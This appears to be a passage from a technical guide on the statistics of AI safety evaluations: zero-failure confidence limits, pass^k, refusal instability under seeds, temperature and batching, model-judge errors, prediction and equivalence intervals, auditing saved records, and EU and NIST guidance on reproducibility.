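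Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also recommends Wilson, for agents with as few as three attempts per task. The exact method is better for a one-sided upper limit after no failures. After 300 episodes without a failure, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.89%, but a policy with that failure rate would pass all 300 almost 7% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

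The worst seed should have its own confidence interval, widened because the team picked that seed after seeing the results. If five policies all fail in 2% of episodes, the worst of them will show five or more failures in 100 episodes about 23% of the time. With five policies, the Bonferroni correction calls for a 99% interval. For 10 failures in 100 episodes, the exact 99% interval runs from 3.8% to 20.2%. The whole interval is above 2%, so chance is a poor explanation for that policy's result.

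### When no episode fails

A clean test still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 300 episodes, the limit is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so $3/n$ is a good approximation of the limit, which doctors know as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to bring the limit below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

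These limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% exact interval for 0 in 300 is 1.2%, so a report should state which kind of limit it uses. *R-BED* notes that the formula also requires independent trials run under the conditions in which people will use the system. Three hundred identical replays of one episode count as a single trial.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a test with no failures favours a low failure rate over one twice as high. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a 0.5% failure rate is about 14 times as likely to pass all of them as one with a 1% rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so passing barely distinguishes them. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size can support claims about common harms but not about rare ones.

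A tougher test can be more informative than a longer one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an adaptive attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack is as strong evidence that a model is the safe one as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of those prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. The attack result helps tell the two models apart, but it doesn't estimate how often either would fail in ordinary use.

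### Clean episodes from a few training seeds

Suppose the 300 clean episodes came from five training seeds, with 60 episodes each. The limit that applies depends on the claim:

| Claim | Independent units | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of these five policies | 300 episodes | 1.0% |
| Failure rate of the worst of these five policies | 60 episodes | 4.9% |
| Share of training runs that yield an unsafe policy | 5 training runs | 45% |

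The last row uses the same formula with $n = 5$, since $1-0.05^{1/5} = 0.45$. If 45% of training runs yielded an unsafe policy, all five runs would still be safe 5% of the time. Running more episodes doesn't lower the 45% limit. Getting it below 10% takes 29 training seeds without an unsafe policy, and below 5% takes 59.

Even the 45% limit assumes that 60 episodes are enough to expose an unsafe policy. That many episodes will nearly always expose a policy that fails in 10% of them, but a policy that fails in 1% has a 55% chance of passing. The limit on the share of policies that fail this rarely rises to 99.5%, so the test gives almost no information about how common they are.

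*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) counted how often an automated evaluator reported a signal in components that had none, and found no false alarms. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate depends on the choice of unit. It is 13.9% with the 20 components as units, and 5.4% when they are split by operating condition into 54 cells. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components and treated the lower figure as descriptive, which is the cautious choice because cells from the same component may fail together.

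If one trained policy passes a safety test, that is only weak evidence that a retrained version will pass. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that small language models from different training runs often fail on different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), even when the training data is the same. Repeating a run with the same seed produced a model almost as different from the original as one trained with a new seed. A developer who retrains a model on a nondeterministic stack should therefore test the new model, even if the seed is the same.

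### Exposure over many episodes

A rare failure becomes likely with enough use, just as a rare flip becomes likely in a long episode. With a failure chance of 0.1% per episode, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent episodes is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} = 0.63$$

The same policy has a 74% chance of completing a 300-episode test without a failure, but it will probably fail at least once in its first 1,000 episodes of use. Keeping the chance of any failure in 1,000 episodes below 5% requires a failure rate below about 0.005%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 58,400 independent episodes without a failure.

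A language model's chance of failure also depends on what the user asks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore gives each query its own risk and calculates the chance that at least one of $n$ queries has a risk above a chosen threshold. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, the chance that 10,000 queries include at least one is again 63%. A small test set may contain none, so its average risk can miss them.

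Researchers can extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test, but the forecasts are rough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The better of its two methods was off by about 2.0 on average on a logarithmic scale with 100 test queries, and by 1.3 with 1,000. Even if these are natural logarithms, an error of 1.3 means being wrong by a factor of almost four.

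### The chance that every attempt succeeds

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with simulated customers, introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a safety test, "succeed" can mean that the agent broke no rule. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task were safe, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only safe ones:

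$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For nine safe runs in ten and $k = 5$, this is 126/252, or 0.5, because a random five of the ten runs will include the one unsafe run half the time.

Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives a higher figure, $0.9^5 = 0.59$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this shortcut is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same safe run several times. On average, it overstates the agent's reliability. Ten runs are too few for either method to give a precise estimate. The 95% exact interval for the agent's safe rate is 55.5% to 99.7%, so the true pass^5 could be from about 5% to 99%.

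The order of averaging matters too. Suppose an agent is always safe on one task and safe 80% of the time on another. Its average safe rate is 90%, and $0.9^5$ is 0.59, but averaging the two tasks' pass^5 values gives 0.66. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share some hidden condition, such as an easy task, pass^k is at least as high as the average rate to the power $k$. A large gap between the two is a sign that the attempts are not independent.

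Two models can have the same average and different values of pass^k. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight attempts on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of attempts and passed all eight on 44% of tasks. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but had a pass^5 of 15.5%. Both benchmarks measure skill, so these figures don't show how consistently the models behave safely.

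Averaging pass^k over training seeds can hide a bad policy as easily as averaging the failure rate can. The even group from the start of this section has a mean pass^50 of 36%, while the uneven group has 80%, although it contains the most dangerous policy of the ten. A team should therefore report pass^k for each seed as well as the mean.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Safety benchmarks often check only once whether a language model refuses each harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how often a second run would give a different result. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

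A request counts as flipped if its five responses at one temperature didn't all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Individual models ranged from 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0 and from 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses, so the mean alone would make that temperature look safest, even though decisions were least stable there. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone.

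With sampling off at temperature 0, the five runs are effectively same-seed reruns. Larsen used no deterministic settings, so rounding differences probably caused some of the flips. The judge caused others. For Qwen 2.5, it gave mixed labels on nine of the 154 requests where all five responses were byte-identical. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 are therefore judge errors, and probably more, because the judge must also have been inconsistent on some responses that differed. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels on only one of 643 requests with byte-identical responses. Larsen couldn't check this for the other two models, so the 7.8% includes both changes in the models' responses and inconsistent labels from the judge.

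The rates also depend on what counts as a change. Over all 20 responses, 24.9% of requests flipped at least once. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the rate fell to 11.4%. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it isn't obvious that the model should refuse. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen assigned these categories by keyword, and the category figures are only rough, because three categories alone imply 132 unstable requests, more than the highest overall count of about 125.

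Five runs will also miss most rare failures. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, five runs have a 10% chance of showing it. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, because their majority label usually matches the majority over a larger set. That is sensible for estimating a model's typical behaviour, but a majority vote discards the responses that a safety test is meant to find. A request that gets four refusals and one set of harmful instructions counts as a refusal. Users can also ask again after a refusal. Where a model complied at least once in the 20 responses, Larsen estimates that the median request would take only two attempts to get compliance.

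### Refusals in different batches

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) tests whether a model's refusals depend on the batch in which the server processes a request, since batching can change the rounding. Its four experiments, all with sampling off, compare a model's responses to the same prompt under different serving conditions. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions serve as controls, because batching might change all kinds of answers equally.

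In the first experiment, across three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, batching changed the label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of control questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the automatic scorer had missed one of the refusals. The corrected rate for safety prompts was about 0.16%. The paper gives no corrected rate for the control questions, so it is unclear whether safety prompts were still more fragile after the correction.

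The second experiment extended the test to 15 models and found no such pattern. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as control labels. The rate for safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and 159 changes were from compliance to refusal while 81 were from refusal to compliance. Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is inevitable, since a label can hardly change if the text doesn't, but developers can still use text changes as an easy way to find fragile models.

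In the third experiment, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect. The test could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first experiment, and server records confirmed a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes, 28 were towards compliance. That share is worrying, but the count is small and the larger experiment found the opposite tendency.

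The fourth experiment gives the best evidence about the cause. On one H100, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the labels changed, while with batch-invariant kernels none did and the text was identical. That drop is far too large to be luck, though 0 in 55 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 5.3%. The 22 in 55 can't be used to estimate how often refusals change in general, because Kadadekar chose only cases that had already changed.

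The paper has other limits. One person judged the 63 cases, and nobody checked the judgments. The second experiment relied on automatic scoring, and scoring errors explained 73% of the cases that Kadadekar reviewed in the first experiment. The models were small, so the rates may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy. Kadadekar advises repeating the refusal test with the model, batch settings and kernels that will serve users.

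## What a safety evaluation can claim about reproducibility

Suppose the five learned policies from the earlier example each run the same 100 episodes in a safety test. A policy's score is the percentage of episodes in which it breaks no rule. The scores are again 62, 71, 74, 78 and 85, with a mean of 74.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. A scripted baseline scores 55 on the same episodes, so the team concludes that its training method produces policies that break fewer rules than the script.

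If the team calls its results "reproducible", readers could take that to mean any of four things. For each meaning, the table gives a wording the team could defend and one that goes too far.

| Claim | Defensible | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Others can recompute the reported figures from the saved records | "The published script turns the saved records of all 600 episodes into our results table, byte for byte." | "Our results are fully reproducible." |
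| Others can regenerate a run byte for byte on a named stack | "On the listed GPU and software, three reruns of the baseline's 100 episodes matched the original logs in every byte." | "The evaluation is deterministic because we fixed every seed." |
| Fresh runs will agree within a stated margin | "We expect five policies from new training seeds to have a mean between 59 and 89 on these episodes." | "Anyone who repeats the training will get 74." |
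| The safety conclusion will hold under other seeds and stacks | "All five policies scored above the baseline on both stacks that we tested." | "The method is safe on any seed and any hardware." |

Evidence that a team can reproduce its figures exactly is rarely evidence that its conclusions about the method are right, because even a lucky run can be regenerated to the last byte. A team that has lost its logs may still be right about its method, but it cannot show where its figures came from.

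### Recomputing the figures from saved records

Re-analysing saved records can give byte-identical results even when rerunning the policy can't. GPU arithmetic, random draws and tool response times vary between runs, but the record of a finished episode is a fixed file. A program that reads 100 records and counts those without a violation adds only whole numbers, so the total is the same whatever order it reads them in.

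Careless scoring code can still produce different output each time it scores the same episodes. A bootstrap without a fixed seed gives a slightly different interval on each run. If several processes score the episodes in parallel, the rows of the results table may appear in the order the processes finish. Some programs write the current date into every file they produce. The team can avoid these differences by sorting the episodes by number, fixing the bootstrap's seed, leaving out the date, and publishing the library versions along with the code.

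Evaluators need to record more than the final scores. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives advice for outside evaluators. It asks them to keep complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the task environment, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings. Each log should also have a label showing whether it comes from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without these labels, a reader given 800 logs can't tell which 600 the published figures came from.

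For a learned policy, the team should also save every action, the scores behind it where they are available, and the reason each episode ended. Publishing a hash of the whole collection with the report lets others confirm that nobody has changed the records since. The hash can't show that the records were complete, so the team also needs a list of the planned episodes, written before the first run. If the list has 600 entries and the collection has 597 records, readers know to ask about the other three.

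This claim is easy to test. It is false if the script produces a different figure, a record is missing, or a number in the table came from an undocumented manual step.

Saved transcripts also let people check for things the original test didn't measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes using a language model to check complete transcripts of customer-service agents against rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal. The comment also reports that some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. A team that has kept its transcripts can correct an answer key and rescore every episode without running the agents again, though it should then publish the old score beside the new one.

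Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish because they contain working jailbreaks or instructions for weapons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A team can publish the scoring code and a hash of the records, and give the records themselves to an auditor, who checks that they match the hash. The team should hash whole files rather than one-word verdicts, because an outsider could hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matches.

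### When a model is the judge

Many safety tests use a language model as a judge to decide whether a response was harmful. The judge is also a learned policy, so its verdict on the same transcript can change between runs. In Larsen's refusal study, the judge gave different labels to some byte-identical responses. Rerunning a scoring script that calls the judge is therefore a new experiment, and its results may not match the published ones.

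To solve this, the team treats the verdicts as data and saves the judge's model version, full prompt and raw output, along with the label that the program extracted from that output. The scoring script starts from the saved labels. ISED lists the judge's prompt and model version among the details that evaluators should make clear, and the International Network wants logs of the judge's work as well as logs of the model under test. The team needs the raw output because the program can extract the wrong label, for instance when it searches for the word "unsafe" and finds it in "I see nothing unsafe here."

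If the verdicts are saved, others can recompute the failure rate from them and should get identical bytes. They can also send the saved transcripts to the judge again, which should give roughly the same verdicts. The share of verdicts that change is worth reporting because it measures the judge's inconsistency separately from any variation in the policy.

Saved verdicts preserve the judge's mistakes along with everything else. Suppose 10 of 500 episodes contain a real violation, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the safe episodes. It will report about 15 violations, a third of them false, and anyone who recomputes the rate will get the same 3%. Only a comparison with human labels can expose the error. The International Network recommends checking a representative sample by hand, and mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the judge's figure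 for all the episodes:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\text{judge's rate on all episodes}+\text{average of (human label}-\text{judge's label) on the sample}$$

If people relabel 100 random episodes and find two violations where the judge found three, the correction is −1 percentage point, and 3% becomes 2%. That correction comes from a single disagreement and has a standard error of about one point, so estimating the rate of a rare failure takes a much larger sample than 100. A team with little time for labelling should also read every flagged episode. This removes the false alarms but won't find violations the judge missed.

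Scoring with an ordinary program avoids the problem where it is possible. A script can check whether an agent deleted a file by comparing the folder before and after, and it will give the same answer every time. But no simple script can determine whether an essay on chemistry would help a poisoner.

### Regenerating a run on a named stack

A claim of byte-identical reproduction covers one hardware and software stack, so the report has to describe that stack in full. It also has to state whether the claim covers training or only the test episodes, because identical episodes don't show that retraining would produce identical weights. Rerunning 100 test episodes from saved weights may take an hour, while retraining may take weeks.

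The evidence for byte-identical reproduction consists of the deterministic settings and a set of reruns in which every hash matched. The reruns alone are weak evidence. A stack on which 63% of reruns failed to match would still produce three matches in a row 5% of the time, by the zero-failure formula from the previous section. The settings give a reason to expect a match, and the reruns check for nondeterminism that the settings did not remove. The reruns are more convincing if someone else performs them on a second machine built to the same specification, with other requests sharing the server.

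A claim of byte-identical reproduction covers only the stack it names. A single differing byte on that stack refutes the claim, but a mismatch on a different stack, like the one Nagarajan and colleagues saw, does not.

Claiming byte-identical reproduction for a scripted baseline takes very little effort, so the team may as well do it. If the baseline's logs no longer match after a software update, something in the task environment has changed, and the team should find out what before it compares any new policy with the old ones.

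### Hosted models that change or disappear

When a model runs on a company's servers, outsiders can't specify the hardware and software it uses, so they can't claim that a run will repeat byte for byte. They also can't be sure they are testing the same model from one week to the next because, as Hatta points out, the vendor can change it, withdraw it, or alter its behaviour in ways that users can't audit. According to the International Network, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by limiting it to less text at a time or rounding its weights to fewer bits. A bug in the serving software or a wrong prompt template can also degrade a model, and an average score may not reveal the problem.

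Evaluators can record the provider, the version name and the time with every response. They can also run a small fixed set of tasks at the start, middle and end of the evaluation and compare the scores. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to five points, so the comparison would catch a broken template but could easily miss a two-point drop. When comparing two hosted models, evaluators can alternate between them. A team that tests one in March and the other in April can't separate the difference between the models from any changes the providers made in between.

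The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This is a sensible way to detect a degraded model, although the developer's scores may come from settings that outsiders don't have.

After the provider withdraws the model, others can still recompute the figures from the saved transcripts, but nobody can run new episodes. If a second team tests a later version and gets a different failure rate, it can't tell whether the first result was luck or the model changed. The claim should therefore give the test dates. "Between 3 and 7 March, the model served under this name refused 96% of the requests" stays true if the model later changes, but "The model refuses 96% of harmful requests" may become false within weeks.

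### How closely fresh runs should agree

A second team trains five new policies by the same method, tests them on the same 100 episodes and gets a mean of 70. Whether that confirms the original 74.0 depends on how much two such means normally differ.

Both means contain luck. If the first experiment has $n$ seeds and the second has $m$, the 95% prediction interval for the second mean is

$$\bar{x}\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

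Here $\bar x$ and $s$ are the first experiment's mean and standard deviation, and $t$ is the earlier section's multiplier for $n$ runs, which is 2.776 for five. With five seeds in each experiment, the half-width is $2.776 \times 8.5 \times 0.632$, or about 15 points, so the new mean should fall between 59 and 89, and a mean of 70 is well inside that range.

The 95% refers to the whole procedure. If many teams each ran five seeds, computed this interval and then ran five more seeds, 95% of the second means would fall inside that team's interval. The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the two groups differ only in their seeds. If the second team also changed the stack or the episodes, a mean of 50 would show a difference without identifying its cause.

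Requiring the new mean to fall inside the original confidence interval (63.4 to 84.6) is the wrong test, because that interval is for the method's true mean, and five new seeds give only another estimate of it. The confidence interval would match the prediction interval only if the repeat had unlimited seeds. When only the seeds have changed, the test rejects about 12% of repeats with five seeds in each group, and about 17% when both groups are large. If the original used 20 seeds and the repeat only five, it rejects more than a third.

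Even official advice can blur this distinction. ISED describes a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeats the evaluation with similar questions. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. But a repeat with 100 new questions would score in that range only about five times in six. The range for a repeat has to extend about ten points to each side of 83%.

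Passing the prediction test is still a modest achievement. It means that the two results don't clearly conflict, which is easy when the interval is 30 points wide. To show that two results agree, a team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision at hand, and writes it down before anyone sees the new scores. It then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the means. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the results agree. (The level is 90% because the test allows a 5% error on each side.)

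If both teams have the same standard deviation and run five seeds each, the interval for the difference extends 10.01 points each way. With a margin of 10 points, the original result would therefore narrowly fail this test even if the two means were identical. For an 80% chance of passing when the true means are equal, each team needs about 13 seeds, or about 50 if the margin is 5 points.

The table applies both tests to some possible second results, with the same standard deviation and a margin of 10 points throughout.

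| Seeds per team | Second mean | Prediction interval | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 59 to 89 | −14 to 6 | No conflict, but agreement not shown |
| 5 | 57 | 59 to 89 | −27 to −7 | Conflict |
| 20 | 73 | 68.4 to 79.6 | −5.5 to 3.5 | Agreement |
| 100 | 71 | 71.6 to 76.4 | −5.0 to −1.0 | A real difference, too small to matter |

In the last row, the second mean falls outside the prediction interval, but the results still agree within the margin. With 100 seeds each, the experiments can detect a three-point gap, but the team had already decided that a gap of that size wouldn't matter.

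With only five seeds, evaluators can publish a prediction interval for others to test, but they have too little data to promise agreement within 10 points.

### Whether the safety conclusion carries over

The team concluded that its method beats the scripted baseline, which can still be true even if the numbers change. A second mean of 57 would conflict with the original 74 but would still be above the baseline's 55. For a safety decision, the conclusion usually matters more than the number, so the report should state the conclusion precisely enough that someone could prove it wrong.

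The 95% interval of 63.4 to 84.6 supports the claim that the method's mean score over new training seeds is above the baseline of 55. A fresh set of runs whose interval lay wholly below 55 would refute it. The claim that every policy from this method beats the baseline is much stronger, because a single new policy with a true score below 55 would refute it. All five policies tested beat the baseline, but that is little support for a claim about every policy. The prediction interval for one new policy runs from 48 to 100, and if the scores are normally distributed, the next policy has about a 6% chance of scoring below 55.

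Reports should use the word "safe" with the same care. A policy that scores 74 is safer than the script, but few people would call it safe, because it breaks a rule in 26% of its episodes.

The team has to test on other stacks to extend the conclusion to them. Suppose it runs the same five saved policies on a second stack, with a different GPU and different serving software, and they score 63, 70, 74, 77 and 85. The differences from the first stack are 1, −1, 0, −1 and 0, which average −0.2 with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 0.8. Comparing each policy with itself removes the large differences between policies, so five policies are enough to show that the second stack shifts the mean score by little more than a point, if at all.

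That result applies only to the second stack. Results from five training seeds are evidence about a sixth because seeds are interchangeable draws. The same inference doesn't work for stacks, which aren't interchangeable and can't be randomly sampled from all existing GPUs and libraries. A claim about stacks should therefore name the ones tested, and these should include the one that will serve users. Training on the second stack could also produce different policies, which testing saved policies there would not reveal.

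A small average shift can hide rare changes in individual episodes. For a claim that a policy never does something, rather than does it less often than a baseline, the relevant figures are the upper limits for clean episodes and clean seeds from the previous section, computed for each stack.

### Whether an auditor needs exact reruns

An auditor may object that saved records prove nothing, because a developer who wants to deceive can edit them. Hatta traces reproducible builds to the same worry, since published source code can't protect users from a compromised build server unless someone can check that the program came from that code. By this reasoning, if nobody can regenerate an evaluation, readers have to take the developer's word for it.

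The concern about forged records is serious, and an auditor should use exact reruns where they are possible. But the auditor doesn't need to rerun every episode. If someone has altered a tenth of the records, a random sample of 29 episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. The developer must not know in advance which episodes the auditor will choose.

If the stack isn't deterministic but the auditor has the weights, the auditor can run a weaker check by feeding the saved transcripts back through the model. If the developer ran the model with sampling off, nearly every recorded token should be the model's top choice or almost tied with it. A passage written afterwards to replace an embarrassing one would probably contain many tokens that the model ranks much lower.

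The auditor can also run new episodes, which is often a better use of time. New episodes test whether the developer's conclusion is true, and the auditor can run them on a hosted model for as long as the provider keeps it available. If the developer forged a failure rate of 0.1% for a policy that really fails 5% of the time, 300 new episodes would expose the forgery, since about 15 of them would fail. If the true rate were 0.2%, though, the auditor probably wouldn't notice the difference, and checking the original records would be the only practical way to detect the forgery.

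So the objection holds for disputes about what happened in a particular episode and for very rare failures, but not for a claim about an average, which an auditor can test without regenerating any of the original runs.

### Whether a wide spread excuses any result

The opposite objection is that reporting a spread lets evaluators excuse almost any later result. A team that publishes "between 59 and 89" can say that a later score of 60 was within the expected range. It could even widen the range by running fewer seeds. With two seeds per group and the same standard deviation, the prediction interval extends 108 points in each direction, which covers every possible score out of 100.

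A wider spread makes the prediction test easier to pass, so a pass doesn't prove agreement. The equivalence test gets harder to pass as the spread widens, so a team that runs only two seeds to avoid being contradicted also gives up any chance of showing that its result holds.

The same applies to safety requirements if the evaluator has to prove that the policy meets them. Suppose a regulator requires a mean score of at least 70. The five policies average 74, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 65.9, so the team hasn't shown that its method qualifies. It can run more seeds, or find out why the policies differ so much and fix the cause. A wide spread would help the team only if the rule were that a method passes unless someone proves it unsafe.

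A wide spread is also a finding. The Princeton University researchers contrast an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. The two can have equal averages, but a developer can fix the first agent's known failures or avoid using it for those tasks, whereas the second may fail on any task. An evaluator who reports only that a new score lies "within the spread" leaves out whether the failures are predictable, which is what a deployer most needs to know.

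These defences all depend on the team choosing the margin, the number of seeds and the pass rule before it sees the results.

### What official guidance asks for

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

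The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for reproducible evaluations and defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent" results from the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Because the results need not be identical, a statistical reproduction can meet this definition. A company may show reproducibility through successful repeats by independent parties, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation, including details of the computing environment. For the accuracy of results, the examples include adequate sample sizes, measures of statistical power, and rerunning evaluations several times under different conditions and in different environments. Such reruns are close to the evidence needed for the claim about other seeds and stacks.

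The chapter also has companies keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A company that kept only this description might be unable to recompute a disputed figure, so a careful evaluator would keep the episode records for as long.

In the United States, NIST announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST calls them preliminary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and are meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

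A companion report on the statistics, NIST AI 800-3 by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends a type of regression that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. The method can also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. NIST illustrates it with 22 language models on three benchmarks and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

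The International Network builds on the NIST draft and gives the most practical detail. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of batching on the provider's side, and asks for several trials per question and a standard error or interval with every result. For risk assessments, it mentions worst-case statistics as an alternative to the mean. It also regards preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing down and approving their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. The preregistration should also state how closely results must match to count as agreeing.

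It deals mainly with tests of capability and excludes adversarial testing, agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it offers the least direct guidance for the evaluations with the hardest reproducibility problems.

### A model statement

For the evaluation in this section, which mixes a scripted baseline with learned policies, a short statement could read:

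The scripted baseline scored 55. Three reruns on the listed stack matched its 100 episode logs byte for byte. The five learned policies (training seeds 0 to 4, fixed before training) scored 62, 71, 74, 78 and 85 on the same episodes. Their mean is 74.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5 between training seeds and a 95% t-interval of 63.4 to 84.6. Reruns of the learned policies may not match the original logs. Five policies from new seeds should average between 59 and 89 on these episodes (95% prediction interval). On a second listed stack, the same five policies averaged 73.8, and all five again scored above the baseline. We tested no other stacks. The published script regenerates every score and interval from the saved records, byte for byte.
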